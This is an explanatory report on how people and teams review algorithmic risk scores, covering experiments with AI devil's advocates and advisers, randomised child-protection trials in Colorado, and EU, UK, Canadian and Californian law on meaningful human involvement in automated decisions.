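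They recruited 350 people, who formed 120 groups and judged eight defendants each. This time, participants made individual predictions before they saw the score. They then discussed the case and made final predictions, and the majority decided. The score came from RiskComp, a model the researchers had deliberately made flawed by excluding Black defendants with fewer than ten prior crimes from its training data. In the experiment's cases, RiskComp was right about 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others. Participants had no warning of this because the practice round included no such defendants.

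The devil's advocate came in four versions. It argued either against RiskComp's prediction or against the group's initial majority, and either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. When it took part throughout, the software checked whether each new message analysed the defendant and supported the view the devil's advocate opposed. If so, the language model wrote a reply questioning the reasoning. A fifth set of groups had no devil's advocate.

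Of the four versions of the advocate, only the one that argued against RiskComp throughout significantly improved accuracy. Groups with this advocate were more accurate than groups without one by 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about 7 percentage points. The improvement could easily be due to chance, because the *p*-value was 0.047, just below the usual cut-off, and the researchers had tested the four versions on several measures. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the arguments may have been unconvincing or may have discouraged people from talking.

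Most of the improvement also came from the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on. For Black defendants with shorter records, where groups most needed to catch the score's errors, no version produced a reliable improvement. The language model was given RiskComp's predictions but wasn't told which defendants were missing from RiskComp's training data. A critic told about that gap could have raised a much better objection than one told only to disagree.

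A critic who disputes every score can make decisions less accurate. If the critic makes reviewers equally less likely to follow right and wrong predictions, accuracy falls whenever the score is right more than half the time. *Beyond Recommender* (2024), which compared roles for an AI that helps people make decisions, found that a devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. When the AI performed poorly, an "analyzer" that supported the decision without directly recommending an answer reduced both.

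In the group experiment, groups with an advocate that posted criticisms of RiskComp only at the start followed correct predictions slightly more often, though the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.062). Criticism may sometimes lead people to examine a sound prediction and accept it for better reasons.

Participants in the most accurate groups, where the advocate argued against RiskComp throughout, gave their own performance the lowest ratings. They also rated their teammates' contributions as less precise and less useful than participants without an advocate did. Some people were irritated when the language model repeated itself or asked about facts that were not in the profile. An agency that judged such a tool by staff feedback might therefore reject the version that helped most. The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model. A newer one might argue better, but people might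 still dislike being contradicted.

A devil's advocate may matter more where some members have power over others, as when a junior caseworker doubts a score that the supervisor accepts. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI challenged the prevailing view in groups of senior and junior members. Some juniors felt less isolated, and one said "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Seniors found the AI less useful as time went on. These are participants' impressions and do not show that the groups made better decisions.

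### An AI that joins the discussion

An AI can also be a member of the group. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) had 20 English teachers in China work in pairs to rank student essays, with an AI as the third member of each group. The AI could ask questions, answer them and vote. Using the nominal group technique, members reviewed the essays in silence, took turns in random order to present their rankings, discussed the differences and then voted separately.

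The teachers thought the AI could make decisions more objective and fair, but it remained a secondary member of the group despite its equal vote. They said it could not take in their arguments or keep up with the discussion, partly because a researcher operated it under fixed rules. The study did not test whether the groups ranked essays more accurately. Its procedure is still relevant to risk scores because each person gives a separate opinion before any of them can conform.

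In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), Ma, Zheng and colleagues designed a discussion between one person and an AI. Participants predicted whether applicants would be admitted to a graduate course. They estimated how much each aspect of an application, such as academic record, affected the applicant's chances, instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. The AI compared these estimates with its own and discussed the differences with the participant, and both could change their estimates.

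Participants who used this system made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately than those who received a recommendation with a conventional explanation. Ma and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were each right only about 50% to 55% of the time, because they expected discussion to help most there. A similar discussion could show a child-protection worker that her assessment differs from the model's only in how much weight it gives an old investigation, but it would not provide the different experiences and knowledge a second person might bring.

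### Explanations for groups

Groups may also use explanations differently from individuals. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 43 people, 12 individually and 31 in eight groups, whether Austria's employment service should deploy an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. Participants could choose from 36 short explanations of the algorithm's data, workings, use and context.

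The explanations helped groups build a shared understanding and find arguments for and against the system. People working alone studied them in more depth and did better on the accompanying tasks, but missed having someone to talk to. This was a small interview study about whether to adopt a system, so it provides little evidence of how a group would review one person's score. Still, an agency might get some of the benefits of both by having people study the explanation individually before they meet.

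### Several scores instead of one

If one score can mislead a whole group, an agency might consult several scores to get more independent advice. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this with 348 people in an online experiment in Japanese. Each person judged 50 cases, first alone and then again after advice from one, three or five AIs. Depending on the group, the cases concerned reoffending by Broward County defendants, people's incomes or the outcomes of speed dates. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of the cases.

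Three advisers led to better decisions than one for income and dating, by about 3 or 4 percentage points, but five did not lead to significantly better decisions than one. For reoffending, the number of advisers made no significant difference. If the advisers' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the researchers trained all the advisers for each task on the same 500 cases, so many of their errors probably overlapped.

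Agreement among the advisers strongly affected participants' decisions. In the reoffending task with three advisers, participants who started with the wrong answer switched 54% of the time when all three advisers were right and 31% of the time when only two were. Participants who started with the right answer kept it 42% of the time when all three advisers were wrong and 75% of the time when only two were. A single dissenter therefore made participants less likely to follow bad advice but also less likely to follow good advice, much as a devil's advocate can.

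Giving more weight to a unanimous panel is sensible if the advisers are independent. Some participants seemed to reason this way, while others described feeling pressure to go along with the majority. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that a designer could exploit this by copying AIs to create an artificial majority. An agency could create one by accident if it bought three instruments built from the same arrest records. Reviewers might take their agreement as confirmation, although all three could have inherited the same error.

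## What happens when teams discuss a score in real cases?

Laboratory groups tend to follow a score more often than individuals do, but their members are strangers who know only what is in a short profile. Child-protection teams in Colorado have case files, a supervisor in the room and colleagues who may remember the family. State rules require these teams to discuss most reports of suspected maltreatment before deciding whether to investigate. Two county agencies have randomly varied whether the team could see a risk score. Researchers followed the children through hospital records in one county and transcribed the meetings in the other.

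### A randomised trial with working teams

In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied teams in one of Colorado's largest counties, which they do not name. Three or four teams met each weekday morning to review the latest reports. Each team had about five members, including at least one supervisor, from a pool of about 170 workers. One member looked up records while another typed notes, and the decision had to be unanimous. Teams screened in about 30% of the children.

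The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The chance of placement was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model's AUC was 0.76. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection, nearly all of which the teams could look up themselves. It did not use the current report, so the teams had important information that the score lacked.

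The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Software randomly assigned each household to have a score or not, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. After a team heard a report read aloud, one member entered the report's number in the tool, which displayed either the scores or nothing. The team then discussed the case. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they wrote it down for 73% of the children who had one available.

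Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure what happened to the children. These records exist whether or not the agency investigated a family, so the trial largely avoids the problem of selective labels.

### Fewer injuries, with some doubt

Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17 in the control group. The *p*-value was 0.068, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise.

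The main outcome was an index of six kinds of hospital visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs or alcohol, and emergencies that proper care might have prevented. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). All six kinds of visit became less common, by 12% to 44%, but none of these declines was statistically significant at the usual level.

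The AEA RCT Registry, a public register of trials in economics, listed the trial by August 2020, before it began. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them into an index. The index weights each kind equally, so rare events such as assaults count for more than they would in a simple total. When the researchers instead used a total that counted each visit once, the fall was 13% (*p* = 0.100).

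The effect was largest among the children who came to the most harm. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, or about 20 fewer children (*p* = 0.004), though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

The team tried and failed to look up the score for 11% of the children assigned to have one. These children did no better than the control group, as one would expect if seeing the score was what helped. However, this estimate is too imprecise to rule out an improvement as large as the main result.

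The randomisation also had faults. A coding error overwrote some assignments, so the researchers excluded 238 children. Another 80 children in the control group had scores available after their family structure changed. When Grimon and Mills made the extreme assumption that children whose assignment changed had no harmful hospital visits, the estimated fall in the index shrank to 0.041 and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.101).

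### The same number of investigations

Access to the score did not change how many children the teams investigated or lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children. With or without the tool, the teams were about as likely to investigate a child with a high score as a child with a low one.

There are reasonable explanations for this. The law requires an investigation of some allegations regardless of the family's history, and prohibits one when the report does not describe abuse or neglect. Many high-scoring children already had open cases, and 30% of children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year.

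Grimon and Mills therefore think the teams made better choices among children with similar scores. They tested this by looking at the children teams screened out. Nobody investigated these families, so the children's later hospital visits show how well the teams had identified who was safe. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score, although this was significant only at the 10% level. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on about 11% of screened-in children when teams had access to it and 6% when they did not.

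When discussing a score, a team might consider how much an investigation would help, as well as how high the risk is. Suppose one child scores 19 but has a caseworker who already visits every week, and another scores 12 but has just moved in with a violent relative. The second child may gain more from an investigation.

The discussion notes provide some evidence of how the score affected the teams. When teams had access to the score, they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes (*p* = 0.059), and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (*p* = 0.039). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history, which left the team freer to consider what had changed.

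These differences are small, and the researchers chose the word lists. Notes record only what one person typed. A remark that the score reflected "prior" reports would count as attention to time even if nobody had examined the history more closely. When the researchers sorted the notes into 131 topics and used the topics to predict whether a team had access to the score, the predictions were only slightly better than chance (AUC of about 0.55).

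Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This is consistent with the score helping teams make sense of complicated histories. But the children in these cases also had the most hospital visits to prevent, so almost any improvement in decisions would have been easier to detect among them.

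### Effects on disparities

When teams did not have access to the score, some groups of children had a higher harm index than others. The table gives these gaps in standard deviations and the estimated change when teams had access.

| Compared with all other children | Gap without the score | Change with the score | *p*-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 0.38 | −62% | 0.546 |
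| Hispanic children | 0.18 | −82% | 0.164 |
| Girls | 0.09 | −80% | 0.101 |
| Children in families receiving food stamps | 0.11 | −55% | 0.172 |

The estimates suggest that every gap more than halved, but none of the changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to a problem with a software command.

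They argue that the estimates are still informative for someone who began with no idea what to expect. If that person thought any change between a 200% reduction and a 200% increase was equally likely, the data make it unlikely that the score widened the gaps for Hispanic children, girls or poorer children. The estimates are less informative for someone who expected a small effect from the start.

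The score may also have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children. In the control group, teams investigated Black children at nearly twice the rate of other children, after accounting for their scores. The gap was especially large among children with below-median scores, at 60 percentage points in Grimon and Mills's text but 43 points in their regression table. In the same table, access to the score reduces the gap by 40 points, which would almost eliminate it.

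This finding rests on very few children. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all scores, the estimated reduction of 13 points was not statistically significant. The result was also not significant in the version of the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which used the full range of scores instead of dividing children at the median.

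### What the score would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the score alone determined the decision, because state law did not allow it. Grimon and Mills instead used the control group to estimate what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

Where the team had made the same decision as this rule, the researchers used the child's actual outcome. Where the team had investigated a child whom the rule would have screened out, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This assumption favours the rule because it excludes any harm from skipping those investigations.

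If the team had screened out a child who would have been investigated under the rule, the researchers had to assume a benefit from the investigation. They calculated the child's outcome as max(*y* − *R*, *H*), where *y* is the child's actual harm index, *R* is the assumed benefit and *H* is the lowest possible value of the index. They used the same *R* for every child and repeated the calculation for a range of values of *R*.

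Under these assumptions the rule can't do worse than teams without the score, so the useful comparison is with teams that had it. Those teams had slightly better results than the rule when *R* was below 1 standard deviation, and similar results when it was higher. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together outperformed either alone, but the differences between these teams and the rule were not statistically significant and could be due to chance. If access to the score reduced harm by less than they estimate in the trial's main result, the rule might do better than the teams.

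A second calculation tested whether teams should have investigated more of the children who scored 20. In the control group, screened-out children with this score had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a rule requiring their investigation might have prevented a lot of harm. When teams could see the score, the index was only 0.1 standard deviations above average. Seeing the score seems to have helped teams recognise which of these children they could safely screen out, although the difference between the groups was again significant only at the 10% level. If teams can see the score, a mandatory rule would therefore add many investigations for little benefit.

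The third calculation needs fewer assumptions because it concerns only who would be investigated, not what would happen to them. A rule of investigating the highest-scoring cases would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than teams made without the score. Teams with the score had smaller gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income than the rule would have produced, though some of these estimates are imprecise.

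All three calculations concern this score, which predicts foster care and does not use the current report. They cannot show how teams would compare with a model that used the allegation or predicted injuries directly.

### Larger teams

Most teams had four to six members, and the number varied from day to day. Grimon and Mills found that having the score reduced some disparities more in larger teams. They could not detect any difference between larger and smaller teams in how much the score reduced harm overall.

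The trial did not assign team sizes at random, so larger teams may have met on quieter days or included more experienced people, and either could have affected the decisions. The trial also had no group in which one person reviewed the score alone, so it tests whether giving a team a score helps but can't show whether a team uses a score better than an individual would.

### Inside the meetings in Douglas County

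Douglas County, a wealthy suburban area south of Denver, introduced a similar score in February 2019. The agency's "RED teams" (read, evaluate, direct) include at least one supervisor and two caseworkers. In *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) describe how they developed the tool and decided when teams should see its output.

They first calculated scores for past reports. The agency had screened in 46% of children with a score of 1, only 0.3% of whom entered foster care within two years. It had screened out more than 40% of those with a score of 20, and 27% of these children were later reported again and placed in care.

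Staff worried that teams that saw a high score first would screen the report in without further thought. During a four-week trial, teams at first saw the score at the start of the discussion, and later saw it only after making a preliminary decision. The county chose the second arrangement. Green and Chen's volunteers also did best in this order, but they did not have to persuade colleagues to change a decision that everyone had just agreed on.

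In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied what teams said when the score appeared. The county filmed 52 meetings soon after it introduced the tool. The 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports, only some of which went to teams with access to the score.

Research assistants transcribed the meetings and timed each stage. The researchers then grouped the workers' remarks into themes. They worked through the material twice independently and settled disagreements with written memos. They used statistical tests to check whether teams decided to investigate more often when scores were higher. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, including just under three minutes on the initial deliberation.

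### Why middling scores had little effect

When a very high or very low score matched the team's decision, workers said something like "makes sense" and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that matched the team's decision.

Mid-range scores frustrated people because a team had to either investigate or not. One worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." In another case, the team was unsure what to do, and a score of 8 only reflected that uncertainty.

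The screen also displayed the percentage of children at each score who entered foster care. Teams could have agreed on a percentage that justified an investigation, but nobody in the transcripts discussed these figures. Grimon and Mills noticed the same thing in their county. The percentages matter because the scores don't rise in proportion to risk. The developers divided children into 20 groups of equal size from lowest to highest risk, so most of the increase in risk comes near the top of the scale. A worker who treats a 12 as an even chance of serious danger has greatly overestimated the risk of removal.

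### Explaining disagreements away

Workers often guessed the score before seeing it, and they usually expected a high number for a family with a long record. When the score surprised them, they tended to look for a fault in the tool instead of reconsidering their decision. Eiermann and colleagues identified three common arguments.

Some workers said the tool gave too much weight to the past. One team screened out a child with a score of 19 because earlier concerns about drug use were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. Others suspected it gave too much weight to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, which teams often discounted unless it put the child in danger. Workers also pointed to context the tool lacked, and in four cases they justified screening a report out partly because the family already had a social worker or the parents had a referral for addiction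 treatment.

The last kind of argument could justify an override, since another investigator's visit may achieve little if a social worker is already involved. The objection about the past is weaker because nearly every high score reflects a family's history. A team could use it to dismiss almost any high score, including those that correctly indicate danger.

Workers also misunderstood which data the tool used. They saw parents' criminal records during the meeting and often assumed, wrongly, that the score included them. A team might therefore reject a score in the mistaken belief that a parent's arrests had inflated it. Staff had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials.

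The transcripts do not include what later happened to the children, so they cannot show whether these overrides were mistakes. They do show that teams examined the score's faults only when it differed from their own judgment, so they would not have questioned a wrong score that supported a wrong decision.

### Two changed decisions

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because key information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, one worker brought up the child's cuts again and said that nobody could rule out abuse. In the second, the team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable. The team then contacted the colleagues handling the earlier report and proposed a single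 investigation.

In both cases, the score prompted someone to take an existing doubt more seriously. The score contained no information about the cuts or the allegation of sexual abuse.

The statistical test showed no significant relationship between a report's score and the team's decision (*p* = 0.72). This is weak evidence that scores rarely changed decisions, although Eiermann and colleagues treat it as confirmation. With so few reports, the data are compatible with a ten-point increase in the score reducing the odds of an investigation by about 60% or raising them by about 80%. Grimon and Mills also found almost no relationship between scores and investigations, in a trial where access to the score appeared to improve the children's health.

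People may also have behaved differently on camera. The study covers one county in the tool's first months, and teams might have come to trust the score more, or ignore it more, as they gained experience.

### The Douglas County trial

The transcripts came from a larger randomised trial by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, published in 2025. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aide* says the trial was due to last a year and produce results in mid-2020.

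Grimon and Mills report that access to the score slightly shortened discussions and somewhat changed investigation rates. Eiermann and colleagues add that teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases, but no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. They suggest, as Cheng and Chouldechova do for Allegheny County, that workers may have worried most about missing a child in danger.

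The trial was too small to show whether the score made children safer, partly because COVID-19 disrupted it. The county also randomly chose each day which teams would have access to the score, so a family reported again could move from one group to the other. If half the teams had access each day, a family whose first report went to a team without the score would have a 75% chance of being scored in at least one of its next two reports. The two groups would gradually become more alike, which would hide any lasting effect. Grimon and Mills avoided this by assigning each household once for the whole trial.

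### Can both findings be right?

Access to a score appeared to prevent injuries in Grimon and Mills' county, while teams in Douglas County almost never changed their minds because of it. The timing of the score may explain part of this difference. Teams in Grimon and Mills' county saw the score before they discussed the case, so it could influence which questions they asked, and they had no earlier decision to reverse. Douglas County's teams saw it only after they had reached a preliminary decision. Counting reversals is a good way to measure the score's influence in Douglas County, but it would miss most of the influence in Grimon and Mills' county. Neither trial randomly varied the timing, so this explanation is untested.

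Rare changes can also have a large average effect if they concern the children who would otherwise be harmed most. The children in the worst 1% of Grimon and Mills' harm index were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above average. About 2,580 children in the trial had scores available. If harm fell by six standard deviations for 20 of them, the group's average would fall by almost 0.05 standard deviations, nearly the entire effect. Those 20 would be fewer than 1 in 100 of the children, and Douglas County's two changed decisions were also about 1 in 100 of the reports in the transcripts.

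The same arithmetic is a reason for caution. So few decisions could have produced the result only if the score drew attention to some of the children in greatest danger and the investigations then protected them. A similar difference could also arise if the control group happened to include a few more badly injured children. The evidence that teams chose better makes chance a less likely explanation, but some of that evidence is also borderline. Another trial of similar design would be the best way to find out whether the result was due to chance.

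The field studies do not support the simple prediction, drawn from laboratory work, that groups will defer to a score. But the tasks differed. Chiang and colleagues' groups saw a yes-or-no prediction about a stranger, while the Colorado teams saw a numerical score without a recommendation and could compare it with a detailed report.

### Who built the tools and who tested them

Rhema Vaithianathan and her colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a university research group in New Zealand, developed both Colorado tools after working on Allegheny County's tool. Grimon and Mills describe themselves as independent of the developers, and a Princeton research centre funded their study. But the developers ran the randomisation and supplied the scores, and the study is part of a wider research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. The hospital records came from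 a separate source, so the health results depend less on the developers.

None of the researchers who studied the Douglas County transcripts helped to develop its tool, but three of the four also conducted the county's trial. The county supplied their data. Eiermann and colleagues thank Ruby Richards and Nicole Adams for comments on drafts, and Vaithianathan and colleagues thank the same two for their leadership at the county while the tool was being developed. The researchers have published their analysis code and coding procedures, but they must eventually destroy the transcripts to protect the families, so nobody else will be able to check how they interpreted the discussions.

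## What must a human reviewer do for the review to count in law?

Several legal systems protect people from decisions that a machine makes alone, so they must define how much a person has to do before a decision no longer counts as automated. European Union law has the most detailed rules. Most of the evidence so far comes from American courts and agencies, which those rules do not bind, but it helps show what the rules would require in practice.

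### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. Its leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the company involved.

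The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. Public agencies would mostly need the third exception.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU requires any national law that authorises automated decisions to provide at least the same rights. Such a law must also require sound statistical methods and steps to correct inaccurate data, reduce errors and prevent discrimination. Under an explanatory recital to the GDPR, automated decisions should not concern a child, which would matter to a child-protection agency that wanted to automate its screening.

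According to EU data protection regulators, an organization cannot avoid the ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. In their view, a decision is still solely automated if the employee routinely applies the automated result without any real influence on it. For the involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

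In Allegheny County, only a supervisor could override a "mandatory" flag, so the supervisor's review would be the one that counts for flagged reports under the European test. A supervisor who approved every flag without opening the file would fail that test despite having the authority to override. Supervisors overrode many flags, which is good evidence that people influenced the outcome but does not show that they considered the relevant data, since a supervisor could override flags at random.

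The test matters because Article 22 protects people only against solely automated decisions. Once a reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful, neither the article's ban nor its guarantee of human intervention applies. If a court accepted a reviewer's glance at a case as meaningful, the person could lose both protections.

The GDPR does not cover the police, prosecutors, criminal courts or prisons when they use personal data to deal with crime. A separate 2016 EU directive covers them. It requires member states to ban solely automated decisions that harm a person's legal position or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. A European parole board would normally come under the directive, and a child-protection agency under the GDPR.

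### When producing the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

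Hesse's data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability about someone. No one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score was too low. Because the banks drew "strongly" on the score, producing it was already a decision about the applicant.

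The CJEU also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to information about the logic behind it. Under that reading, SCHUFA could have withheld this information because it would not have counted as making a decision, and the bank could not have provided it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

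Under the ruling, SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful unless one of the three exceptions covered it. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of such scores but not their production.

On this reasoning, an organisation can't rely only on an employee signing the final letter, because the test is how much the score determines the outcome. But the CJEU did not say how often decisions must follow the score before the recipient counts as drawing strongly on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for commentary on constitutional law, it is less clear that a score is a decision than that the other conditions were met. It also points out that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. A different finding about the banks could have led to a different result.

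Some American examples would be easier to classify than others. California's prisons bar everyone who scores 5 on the CSRA from two reentry programmes, so the score alone decides their exclusion. The judge in Dane County overrode about half of the PSA's cash bail recommendations, which is far from following the score in almost all cases.

A court could not measure reliance by the rate of agreement alone, though, because the Dane County judge's decisions usually matched the PSA even when the judge had not seen it. A comparison of decisions made with and without the score would be much better evidence, but few agencies have one.

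The argument about a legal gap is also weaker when the same body produces the score and makes the decision, as Allegheny County does. The county can't say that it lacks the formula or that someone else made the decision. The main question is then whether its staff were meaningfully involved.

The EU is considering changes to Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, objects that the European Commission's proposal would abandon the article's general ban and make automated decisions easier. In April 2026, the presidency of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, circulated a softer compromise. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the compromise would keep the ban and its limited exceptions, but would clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have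 made the decision.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that governments had agreed a position on the wider package of data rules. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament agrees its own position. The existing Article 22 remains law in the meantime.

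### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight directly, and applies even when a person makes the final decision. Its strictest duties are for high-risk systems, most of which it lists by use in Annex III. These include credit scoring and certain tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. Annex III has no separate entry for child-protection screening, so a tool like Allegheny County's would count as high-risk only if it came under another heading. A tool like the PSA, which adds up a small number of points, may not meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

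Article 14 mainly concerns how companies design these systems. The consolidated law on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires them to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
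- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the duties can be lighter for a system with lower risks.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The organisations must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

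Allegheny County's faulty scores show why the design duties could matter. Staff might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, although Article 14 does not specifically require that. The duty to provide support could matter too, because a competent reviewer with full authority may still miss an error without time to read the file. Article 26 does not state whether "support" includes enough time.

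The provision on automation bias looks weaker. A company must enable reviewers to remain aware of the bias, but awareness may not help them resist it. The written warnings in the earlier COMPAS experiment did not significantly improve accuracy. Neither article requires an organisation to measure how often its reviewers catch errors. An agency could comply with the wording of Article 26 by appointing trained caseworkers with the power to override a score, even if their overrides made decisions worse.

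The Act requires more for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exemption covers many of the settings where a wrong match could do the most damage.

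Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 9% of the false matches but only 81% of the true ones. The benefit would be smaller if both misread the same blurred photograph. Separate checks also avoid the over-reliance that Chiang and colleagues found in group discussions. The Act does not require a second reviewer for scores that predict reoffending.

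None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two starting dates, following the EU's 2026 amendments. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including reoffending scores and credit scores, start on 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices and machinery, start on 2 August 2028.

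### The UK, Canada and California

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles. The UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. An employee's approval may therefore not count if a score largely determined the outcome. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify whether particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement.

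The consequences of failing the UK test are milder than in the EU. Organisations may automate most significant decisions as long as they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. In many cases, UK law would therefore allow the first human review to happen after the decision, and only if the person asks for it. The official text still marked most of the new articles as not yet in force in late January 2026, while Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, a legal reference page, lists the old Article 22 as repealed and replaced.

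Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, even when a system only assists an official. A department must rate the system's likely impact on a scale from level I (minor and easily reversed) to level IV (very serious and irreversible). The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

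This makes it fairly clear when a department needs a human decision-maker. It is less clear what that person has to do, because an official who accepts every recommendation still formally makes the final decision. The European and UK tests are stronger on this second question because they look at what the reviewer contributes.

California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete definition. Its rules on automated decision-making technology cover businesses that use it to replace human judgment, or substantially replace it, in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. A business avoids the rules if a person is involved who

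- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Businesses that already use the technology for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules do not cover California's courts, prisons or child-protection agencies, because the underlying privacy law applies to businesses. SB 1248, a state bill, failed in 2026.

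Some of the Douglas County caseworkers might have failed the Californian test if it had applied to them. They had authority over the decision and discussed each report in detail, but they often misunderstood which data the score used, so it is doubtful whether they knew how to interpret it. They would still have satisfied a rule that required only that a person make the final decision.

### Can reviewers do what the rules require?

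Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Yiling Chen described earlier, argues that laws of this kind rest on a mistaken assumption about people. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise that officials may depart from the algorithm, and others require meaningful human input.

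Green's first objection is that the available evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight these policies expect. Requiring "meaningful" input does little if nobody knows how to produce it.

He also objects that ineffective oversight can do harm by making a bad tool seem acceptable. An agency that cannot defend an algorithm's accuracy or fairness can answer critics by pointing to the official who reviews each result. Legal scrutiny then falls on that official's conduct rather than on whether the agency should have adopted the algorithm.

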